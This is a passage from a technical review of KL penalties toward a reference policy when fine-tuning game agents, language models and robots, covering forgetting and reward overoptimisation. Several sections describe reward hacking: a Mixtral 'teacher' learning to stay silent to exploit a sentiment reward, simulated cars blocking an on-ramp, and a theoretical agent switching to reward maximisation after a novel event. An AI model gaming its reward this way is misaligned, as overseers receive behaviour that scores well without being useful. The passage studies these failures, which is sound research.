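The two preference-based entries scored slightly below ordinary behavioral cloning, though the differences are too small to mean much. The rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one older graphics card for all four tasks. Neither entry's description includes a penalty toward the frozen play policy, so the contests show how hard preference learning is with limited feedback and compute, but give no evidence about the effect of such a penalty.

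### Preference methods with a built-in reference

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises the derivation. It starts from the reward-tilted reference, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty. Solving its formula for the reward gives

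r = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the rescaling factor Z, because it is the same for both options. For two recorded runs, the loss becomes

−ln σ(β · [D(preferred) − D(rejected)])

where D is the sum of ln(π/π_ref) over the actions in a run. Training makes the preferred run more probable and the rejected one less so, both relative to the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the two sums have to differ by about 30 nats before the policy implies a 95% preference for the better run. Over 200 steps, that is 0.15 nats per step.

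This is less exact for games than for text. Z cancels only if both runs begin in the same situation, as two answers to one prompt do. Minecraft runs in different worlds don't meet this condition, and a run can go well just because it started near some trees or had good luck along the way. The reference policy also enters the loss only through actions in the recorded runs, so if none of them includes a furnace, the loss does not directly preserve the ability to smelt iron.

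In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) avoided that loss of skills by leaving the policy unchanged. They used GROOT and STEVE-1, two Minecraft agents that take a goal as well as the current view. The goal is a list of numbers computed from a prompt, such as a short text or video. The team recorded around 100 runs, labelled the best and worst, and used the DPO loss to adjust only those numbers. The reference was the same frozen policy with the earlier goal. In most tasks the labels came from the game's own reward, so people supplied few of the preferences.

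Across 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. These averages give a lot of weight to tasks with very low starting scores, such as one that rose from 1.2% to 7.4%. Zhao and colleagues also used DPO to fine-tune the whole policy. In familiar settings, this often worked about as well as adjusting only the goal, but the goal-only method did 13.4% better when the starting conditions and surroundings changed.

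They also trained whole policies on four tasks in sequence. In familiar settings, even plain fine-tuning beat goal tuning on two of the three tasks they scored, but in unfamiliar settings it did worse on all three. Overfitting to the training worlds may therefore have been a bigger problem than forgetting.

Goal tuning has the same basic limit as the right-hand pad experiment. If the frozen policy never completes a task, there are no good runs to prefer. Zhao and colleagues say the policy must already be at least marginally able to do the task.

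Researchers have also used preferences to tune robots trained on demonstrations, though not on human play. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies irreversible actions as an obstacle to using language-model preference methods on robots. A robot that has spilled a drink cannot easily try again from the same point, so matched pairs of attempts are hard to collect.

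*FDPP* (2025) used an explicit KL penalty with a reward model trained on 1,024 human-labelled pairs for each task. A large coefficient left the robot's behaviour almost unchanged, and a smaller one let it follow the reward model more closely. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) weight the demonstrations and preferences by how uncertain each is. They prove an upper bound on the reward an agent loses while learning from preferences, and this bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulated tasks, their method lost less reward than either cloning or preference learning alone.

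## Comparison with the reference policy in language-model training

Language-model developers began using a KL penalty in 2019, the same year as AlphaStar. A language model is also a policy, because it observes the text so far and chooses the next token, which is a word or part of one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style and to summarise articles, using a reward model based on human choices. They penalised divergence from the starting model, an idea taken from earlier work on music and dialogue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same penalty to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

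### The two objectives

The Minecraft agent's training minimises a loss that includes the forward KL:

L_RL + ρ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Ziegler and colleagues instead subtracted the penalty from the reward. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm is a sum over the tokens in the response. (Ziegler and colleagues write ρ for the reference model, while Baker and colleagues write ρ for the coefficient.)

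| | OpenAI's Minecraft agent | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | play policy after further cloning on early-game video | GPT-3 after supervised training on written demonstrations |
| Penalty | forward KL, in the loss | reverse KL, subtracted from the reward |
| Coefficient | 0.2 at first, then decaying | 0.02 |
| Reward | fixed points for each item | reward model trained on human rankings |
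| Episode | 12,000 actions | one response of up to 1,000 tokens |
| Use of pretraining data | none | continued training on pretraining text |

The KL coefficients for InstructGPT and the Minecraft agent have no common scale, so InstructGPT's smaller coefficient does not mean that it was ten times as free to change. With β = 0.02, a 1-point gain from InstructGPT's reward model offsets up to 50 nats of divergence over the whole response, or 0.25 nats per token in a 200-token response. With a 1-point lead, people should prefer the new response about 73% of the time. The Minecraft penalty applies to each frame and is weighed against points for items.

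Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the style tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic. They asked people to judge only the style, so the reward alone would have led the model to write incoherent text in that style. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, whereas Baker and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent forgetting.

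The KL penalty mainly keeps latent skills available for exploration in games, while in language models it mainly limits exploitation of the reward and loss of fluency. This difference follows from the tasks. GPT-3 can already write a complete response to almost any prompt, and every response gets a score, so exploration is less of a problem, but the score comes from a reward model that can be wrong. In Minecraft, the item rewards are accurate, but the agent may need thousands of correct actions to reach the next one. The forward KL, the usual choice in games, restores actions the agent has abandoned, and the reverse KL, the usual choice in language models, discourages unfamiliar outputs. Game agents tuned on human preferences face both difficult exploration and a reward model that can be wrong.

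Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same coefficient β could end up at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β by at most 2% at each update to hold the divergence near a target. One target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token.

### Pretraining text as a form of replay

InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's abilities despite the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues saw its scores fall on public tests of reading comprehension, translation and other skills. To reverse this, they added a term to the objective:

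γ · average of ln π(text) over GPT-3's pretraining data

This term rewards the model for continuing to predict the text it originally learned from. The team set the term's coefficient, γ, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. The table gives scores for the largest models, prompted with a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT, KL penalty only | InstructGPT, KL penalty and pretraining text |
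|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term corresponds to replay cloning in NetHack, and the KL penalty to kickstarting. The KL penalty applies to responses to customers' prompts, the situations the model visits in fine-tuning, while the pretraining term applies to stored text, most of which is very different from those prompts. Because the pretraining term uses the original text as its target instead of a frozen model's probabilities, it is closest to the continued cloning of DeepMind's Playhouse agents.

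A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in a model with 1.3 billion weights by removing the term, using the original GPT-3 as the reference and raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results, so the choice of reference did not explain the failure. This is good evidence from outside games that rehearsing the old data protects skills that a KL penalty applied only to current situations does not.

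Adding the pretraining term did not stop the losses completely. When the team trained with it for twice as long, scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and then fell slightly below them.

### Flawed rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a language model can move from its starting point before optimising a flawed reward makes it worse. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these imperfect copies and compared the copy's score with the gold score.

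For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows the curve

R = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. As KL increases, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, even while the reward model's score keeps improving. Under the formula, the gold score returns to its starting level when KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

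Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. On this evidence, the penalty works much like early stopping, mainly limiting how far the model diverges from the reference policy. This is compatible with InstructGPT's results, where people rated responses best at a KL coefficient (β) of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at both 2 and 0, where a model can diverge past the point at which quality peaks.

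Gao and colleagues tested only one reinforcement-learning setup, and their conclusion does not carry over to the diamond-pickaxe experiment. The Minecraft agent trained without the KL penalty never got past the crafting table, so stopping its training earlier would not have produced an iron pickaxe. In that experiment, the penalty changed what the agent could learn as well as how far its policy moved from the pretrained one.

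*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Building the reference policy into the loss, as these methods do, therefore does not prevent overoptimisation either.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Some policies can then obtain an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, the best policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens.

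A made-up example shows how a policy can gain a large reward while the KL penalty stays small. Suppose the reference model has one chance in 100 million of writing a response that the reward model wrongly scores at 10,000 points. If fine-tuning raises that chance to 1% and changes nothing else, the average reward rises by 100 points, but the reverse KL is only about 0.13 nats. If the response instead had one chance in a trillion and a wrong score of a million, raising its chance to 0.1% would add 1,000 points to the average reward, with a reverse KL of only about 0.02 nats. In both cases the model behaves as before at least 99% of the time, so it is no more useful.

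Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so heavy-tailed errors may be a problem for future rewards but do not explain failures already seen. The risk is small for many game agents. Minecraft's item rewards have no such errors, and the Bleeding Edge team rescaled its reward model's scores to between 0 and 1, which rules out enormous errors.

### How much language models forget

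Experiments from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning makes language models forget very little. *RL's Razor* compared it with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For each task, the team trained dozens of versions of the three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with different settings, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks covering skills such as programming and general knowledge. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. The reinforcement learning used a simple reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

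The team repeated the comparison with the robot policy OpenVLA, training it to pick up a can in simulation and testing it on opening and closing drawers. The result was similar, so resistance to forgetting is not unique to text.

To find the cause, they built a small task in which a network says whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. It may answer with any digit of the right parity, so many different ways of answering are equally correct. They first trained the network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The forward KL from the original network, measured on the digits, predicted the drop in clothing recognition with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted it with an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, the KL was a weaker predictor,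 with an R² of 0.71.

*RL's Razor* attributes the difference in forgetting to where the training examples come from. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of correct answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original policy. Supervised labels can pull the model towards a distant solution, for instance when every even digit is labelled 0. When the team chose the labels that required the smallest KL change, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

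*Retaining by Doing* reached a similar conclusion about forgetting with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. The team trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and tested it on the other two tasks as well as on mathematics problems and two sets of safety prompts. In the table, a gain is the improvement on the training task and a drop is the average decline on the others, both in percentage points. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

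| Model and training task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, but removing it made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The source of the data mattered more. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers also caused little forgetting, provided the team collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data rather than using only answers from the original model.

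The two papers reach different conclusions about how well KL predicts forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between forgetting and the forward KL on the new task was only 0.52. A small Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO diverged by 70.6 and forgot nothing, while the same model trained on its own original answers to MMLU questions diverged by 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, since longer answers can accumulate more KL. But even within MMLU, the supervised method with the larger divergence forgot less. A small KL on the new task is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its old skills.

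### Why game agents forget more

These results seem to conflict with the evidence from games, where plain reinforcement learning cut a NetHack agent's score from 5,218 to 647. The comparisons are partly different, because the language-model papers compare forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised training, while the game experiments compare reinforcement learning with and without protection against forgetting. But the drops for GRPO are close to zero in absolute terms, so the different comparisons don't fully explain the apparent conflict.

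One possible explanation is that a language model keeps receiving every kind of prompt however it performs, while a game-playing agent sees later states only if it reaches them. InstructGPT was trained for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, so it saw each prompt about eight times. If an update damaged its answers to one kind of prompt, it would soon see that kind again and the reward would correct the damage. A Minecraft agent that is still learning to collect logs doesn't get far enough to use a furnace, so the reward can't correct damage to that skill. This explanation is an inference that neither language-model paper tests.

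The robot-arm experiment supports the steady-practice explanation, since forgetting disappeared there when the known tasks came first. But steady practice can't explain the language-model results by itself, because the benchmarks that measured forgetting were not among the training prompts. A Llama model trained on arithmetic puzzles sees no safety prompts, yet it keeps its performance on them. The robot in *RL's Razor* never practised with drawers while it was learning to pick up cans. These skills survived even though they were as far out of reach during training as the furnace is for a beginner in Minecraft. InstructGPT, however, received varied prompts throughout training and still got worse at reading comprehension. It scored 52.0 on SQuADv2 after reinforcement learning with the KL penalty alone, compared with 65.9 for its supervised counterpart, so reinforcement learning does not always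 preserve a language model's other skills.

How much the policy has to change probably matters too. A reward for correct answers can teach a model only if it already gets some answers right, so a modest shift in probabilities may be enough. The game agents had to change more and train for longer. The MMLU runs in *Retaining by Doing* probably took fewer than a thousand updates, compared with 4,000 for InstructGPT and tens of thousands for the NetHack agent. *Retaining by Doing* also found, in a simplified simulation, that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

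Another difference is the untrained value function, which is a suspected source of damage in Minecraft. GRPO doesn't need a value function because it compares several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used one but initialized it from the reward model. Model size is a less likely explanation. *RL's Razor* found the same trade-off in supervised training of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and larger networks did not reliably help in the robot-arm task.

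The evidence fits the view that small changes to the policy leave most unused skills intact, in both language models and robots, while large changes let unused skills decay as training repairs those in regular use. On this view, the decay hurts game agents most because they need the unused skills later in the same task. A direct test would train a language model on a series of linked problems, releasing each one only after the model solved the last, and compare this with training on the same problems in random order. If seeing the later problems steadily throughout training matters, the model should lose more of its ability on them when it has to solve the earlier ones first.

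### Training without a frozen reference

Many developers have dropped the penalty for reasoning models, which learn to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. According to Lambert, the developers of the language model GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 without a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a method for training agents that work through a computer's command line. The penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient to zero in the final version.

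Lambert's main reason for the change is that checkable rewards are much harder to exploit than reward models. Item counts in Minecraft and wins in StarCraft II are also checkable, so game developers who use such rewards have equally little need for protection against a flawed reward. They still need to preserve latent skills.

The second reason, faster improvement, may carry over to agents that already succeed often, such as the robot navigation policy that did better without the penalty. It does not apply to the diamond-pickaxe task, where the agent without the penalty soon stopped improving. Unlike a Minecraft agent, a reasoning model that samples several answers to each problem can often find a correct one without a reference policy to guide its exploration.

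Lambert also argues that reinforcement learning keeps a model fairly close to its starting point without any penalty. The experiments on language models support this for short training runs on tasks the model can already partly do. Relying on it in a long game would be unwise, given the NetHack results.

Developers of language-model agents now worry more about a different kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy that learns from them. In large training systems, the two can differ because the generating copy is slightly out of date or runs on different software. The resulting errors grow with the length of the task. In TMax, training was stable with fewer than five turns and became less so beyond ten. New methods therefore exclude tokens from the update when their probabilities differ too much between the two copies, which is closer to PPO's clipping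 than to a penalty toward the original model. Game systems that collect play on thousands of machines could have the same mismatch, and the same fix should work there. Like clipping, though, it would not stop the slow loss of a skill over many rounds.

A moving reference, such as the moving average of weights that Zhang and Ba used, is a compromise between a frozen reference and no reference. It suits a reasoning model that no longer benefits from staying close to its starting policy and only needs steady updates. A game agent with skills it has yet to use would still need a frozen copy or stored play to protect them, because a moving reference drifts with the agent.

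## What the penalty does not protect, and what can replace it

The KL penalty compares the agent's policy with the pretrained play policy one action at a time, in the situations the agent visits. It does not compare where those actions lead, so an agent can stay close to the play policy at every step and still end up where no player would. The penalty also treats the play policy as equally reliable everywhere, so the agent can copy it even in situations where that policy is unreliable.

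### Small changes that add up

Imagine a tuned policy that diverges from the reference by only 0.01 nats at each step. Under the reverse KL, the divergence over a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the games the tuned policy plays. A ten-minute Minecraft game has 12,000 steps, so the total is

0.01 × 12,000 = 120 nats

Making an outcome almost certain takes a total KL divergence of about ln(1/p), where p is the outcome's probability under the reference policy. In principle, 120 nats is enough for an outcome with a probability of e⁻¹²⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵². Because divergence adds up over the steps of a game, keeping it tiny at each step rules out almost no endings.

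For example, if the reference policy steps left or right with equal probability and the tuned policy steps left 57% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01 nats per step. After 12,000 steps, the reference policy will usually be within about 220 steps of where it started, while the tuned policy will be about 1,680 steps to the left.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same problem in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the original policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

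They therefore penalised divergence from the starting policy in the states and actions visited over time. This divergence is impossible to calculate directly in a large environment, so they trained a second network to distinguish the tuned policy's experience from the starting policy's, and used its output to reduce the reward. They preferred χ² divergence to KL because it penalises unfamiliar states much more heavily. If the tuned policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the starting policy, that state counts as 999 in the average for χ² but only as ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for KL.

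Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings where the training reward is flawed but a better measure of success is available for evaluation. In the traffic simulator, the reward is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway's on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck. The table shows median scores on the true goal over five runs, where higher is better.

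| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as a χ² penalty on actions (16.94) |

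The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in every setting, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks it left the policy about where it started. For the language model, penalising actions is the same as penalising visited states, because the whole response counts as one action and nothing follows it.

The results make every kind of penalty look better than it would in practice, because each figure uses the coefficient that scored best on the true goal, and a developer with only a flawed reward could not measure that score. More generally, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their penalty gives a lower limit on how well the policy does at the true goal, provided the flawed reward correlates with that goal under the starting policy and the tuned policy stays within states and actions the starting policy sometimes visits. They also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities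 can give such a guarantee.

This approach could harm a Minecraft agent if the penalty were based on the states that OpenAI's play policy visits. That policy never gets as far as smelting iron unprompted, so the penalty would discourage the agent from reaching a furnace with iron ore. The states in the human recordings would be a better basis, because players do smelt iron. Where the reward is accurate, as it is for Minecraft items, the aim of fine-tuning is to reach states the play policy never reached.

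### Where nobody has played

A cloned policy learns what to do in the situations its demonstrators met. In other situations its actions are guesses, but it can still assign them very high probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied this in simulated robots whose policies output a mean action and a variance. The variance should grow in states the demonstrations don't cover, but in the experiments it shrank towards zero.

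A small variance makes the penalty enormous. When the two policies have different standard deviations, the formula given for the excavator becomes

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½

where μ and σ are the tuned policy's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the reference policy's. With σ at 0.1 and the means 0.1 apart, shrinking σ₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 0.5 to about 97 nats. The penalty then pulls hardest in the places where the reference policy knows least.

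To check that the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and changed only its variance. As they reduced it, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the tuned policy's returns stalled or collapsed.

To fix this, they built the reference policy from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the stored demonstrations and becomes less certain away from them. They tested it on a simulated hand opening a door, using 25 demonstrations. Every reference policy had the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time. The tuned policy succeeded at most 20% of the time when the variances came from neural networks, and nearly every time when they came from the Gaussian process. The networks' variances already had a minimum of about 0.01, so preventing very small values is not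 enough. The variance has to rise in unfamiliar states, or the penalty will keep pulling the agent towards bad guesses.

The method would be hard to use in Minecraft. In a simulated running task with 15,000 data points, it raised the time for each round of training from 12 to 47 seconds. Rudner and colleagues leave learning from images to future work. They cite exact Gaussian processes with more than a million data points, but OpenAI's 70,000 hours of video contain about five billion frames.

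Game agents that choose from a list of actions are less exposed to exploding gradients. Under the forward KL, the gradient on an action's logit cannot exceed the penalty coefficient. Under the reverse KL, it can keep growing as the reference policy's probability for an action falls, but only logarithmically. A reference policy that assigns high probability to wrong actions can still hold an agent back, as kickstarting did in the early rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

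### Faults and gaps in human play

The penalty preserves bad habits along with skills. Suppose a play policy wastes 35% of its actions, and each wasted action loses 0.05 points, the value of one plank in the diamond-pickaxe task. After tuning under the forward KL with a coefficient of 0.2, the policy still wastes about 30%. But the penalty doesn't prevent an agent from outperforming people. OpenAI's agent made iron pickaxes in a larger share of its games than the contractors did in theirs.

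Missing skills are a harder problem because lowering the coefficient cannot supply them. The stall at iron smelting suggests that a skill the play policy hardly ever shows may be effectively missing too. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly how the demonstrations limit later learning. Its agent is a virtual robot that must find an object, such as a plant, in an unfamiliar house within 500 steps. The researchers cloned policies from three kinds of demonstration: searches by people, searches by a program that explored until it saw the object, and shortest paths computed from a map.

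For a fair comparison, versions of the three policies were chosen that succeeded equally often in training houses, about 48% of the time, and each was then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. In new houses, the fine-tuned policy cloned from people succeeded 66.1% of the time, the one cloned from the exploring program 51.3%, and the one cloned from shortest paths 43.6%. A shortest path contains no searching, and fine-tuning did not make up for this. These runs had no KL penalty, so the limit came from the starting policy, and a developer cannot remove it by dropping the penalty.

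### Staying close to an imitation

The reference policy only imitates the players, so a tuned policy can be close to it and still be far from them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a simple case. Suppose the players never take a certain action, but the cloned and tuned policies both take it 0.5% of the time. The players' divergence from the cloned policy is only 0.005 nats, and the tuned policy's is zero. But the tuned policy's divergence from the players is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

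Their main argument concerns a highly capable agent with an imperfect reward. It assumes an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a candidate explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the recordings well, there is another that makes the same predictions until something happens that has never happened before, and from then on maximises reward. Both programs fit the recordings equally well. If the second is Δ bits longer than the first, it gets at least 2^−Δ times as much weight.

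Once the event happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward while adding at most Δ bits of divergence in total, however long it continues. Δ is small if a short program can describe the event and the reward. For comparison, the 120 nats in the Minecraft calculation equal 173 bits. More recordings help only because they leave fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

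The proof assumes an ideal imitator that no computer could run and an agent that can find a plan earning nearly the maximum reward. The result is worrying only if such a plan would be bad for people. In the diamond-pickaxe task, a near-maximal reward would mean many diamond pickaxes, which is what the developers wanted. The argument matters more when the reward comes from a reward model or another imperfect measure.

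Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in a language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher talking to a student, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They set a hard limit on the total divergence over each 256-token conversation instead of using a penalty. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, and staying silent after that added very little.

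With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. But that limit still allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 20-nat version 89% of the time and over the 10-nat version 85% of the time. Making conversations longer without raising the limit lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence less common. These results come from only a few runs, and Cohen and colleagues say that the results do not directly confirm the theory. They are still good evidence that a small total divergence can be enough for a lasting change in behaviour.

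Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put an action at 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If one of the models is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models separately might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

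### Other ways to limit the damage

Several simpler methods can replace the KL penalty or work alongside it. They protect against different kinds of damage.

| Method | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | all skills, but only by slowing change | slower learning of the new task |
| Training the value function first | the policy, from bad early updates | extra play before the policy improves |
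| Low-rank updates | the original weights, which stay frozen | less freedom to learn very different behaviour |
| Frozen play policy with a learned correction | the whole play policy, which stays available | running a second network |

A lower learning rate slows both harmful and useful changes. When OpenAI fine-tuned its Minecraft agent without the penalty, the best learning rate was about a seventh of the usual one, but the agent still got no further than making a crafting table.

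Training the value function first addresses a more specific problem, the bad estimates an untrained value function gives. Ramrakhya and colleagues kept their cloned policy frozen for the first 8 million steps and trained only the value function, using the policy's own play. Over the next 4 million steps, they gradually raised the policy's learning rate from zero and lowered the value function's. They compared this method with their own implementation of OpenAI's KL method, starting from a policy cloned from 20,000 human demonstrations.

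| Training after cloning | Success in new houses |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| Reinforcement learning at once | 53.6% |
| Value function first | 56.7% |
| Value function first, with gradual changes in both learning rates | 61.9% |
| OpenAI's KL method | 59.7% |

The value function clearly caused much of the trouble in this task, and the gradual changes in learning rate helped as much as the initial freeze. The method also does not require running a frozen reference policy during training. However, the KL run began with an untrained value function, and Ramrakhya and colleagues report no run that combines the two methods, so adding the penalty might still have helped.

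Their task also gives latent skills little time to decay. Episodes last at most 500 steps, and the cloned policy already succeeded in about half of them, so the agent could practise the whole task from the start. Pretraining the value function can make the early updates more accurate, but it doesn't protect skills in situations the agent isn't visiting. Plain fine-tuning failed in NetHack even with a pretrained value function.

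Low-rank updates, usually called LoRA, limit the form of the change to the network. For a frozen matrix of weights W₀, training learns two much smaller matrices, A and B, and the network uses

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 32, A and B together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W₀. A developer can restore the original policy by removing BA. But while BA is in use, it affects the agent in every situation, so a low-rank update can still interfere with an unused skill. Last-layer tuning has the same weakness. Many researchers choose LoRA for other reasons. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), for example, uses it to save computing power.

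A more complete safeguard is to leave the play policy unchanged and learn a separate correction to it. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, residual Q-learning, which adapts a policy to an extra reward without knowing the reward behind its original behaviour. It learns a value C(s, a) for each action and combines it with the frozen policy:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s)^k · exp[C(s, a)/α]

Here π₀ is the frozen policy, α sets how random the new policy is, and k sets how much weight π₀ gets. If k is 1 and C is the same for every action, the new policy is identical to π₀.

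However, the correction is also a network, so it can suffer the same interference between situations. The agent could stop showing a skill that the frozen policy still has. A developer could recover the skill by turning the correction off, or could penalise large corrections in stored states, much as replay cloning does. No published work appears to have tested either idea on a game agent cloned from human play.

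### Large vision-language-action models

Recent work on robots suggests that large pretrained models may need less protection. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models on a series of simulated tasks without returning to earlier ones. They used LoRA and GRPO, with no KL term in the objective. The table gives final average success rates, in per cent, on three sets of tasks.

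| Method | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| New weights for each task | 79.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Replaying demonstrations | 80.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Slower learning in pretrained layers | 69.9 | 84.1 | 86.9 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Training on all tasks together | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

With plain fine-tuning, average success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 percentage point, and it rose on the long tasks. Success on tasks left out of training rose by 3 to 6 points. The methods meant to prevent forgetting therefore had little to correct, and several made the new tasks harder to learn. Giving each task its own weights guarantees that no earlier task gets worse, but it also prevents training on one task from improving another. This would be difficult to use in Minecraft, where all the skills belong to one continuous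 task and the agent gets no signal for when to switch weights.

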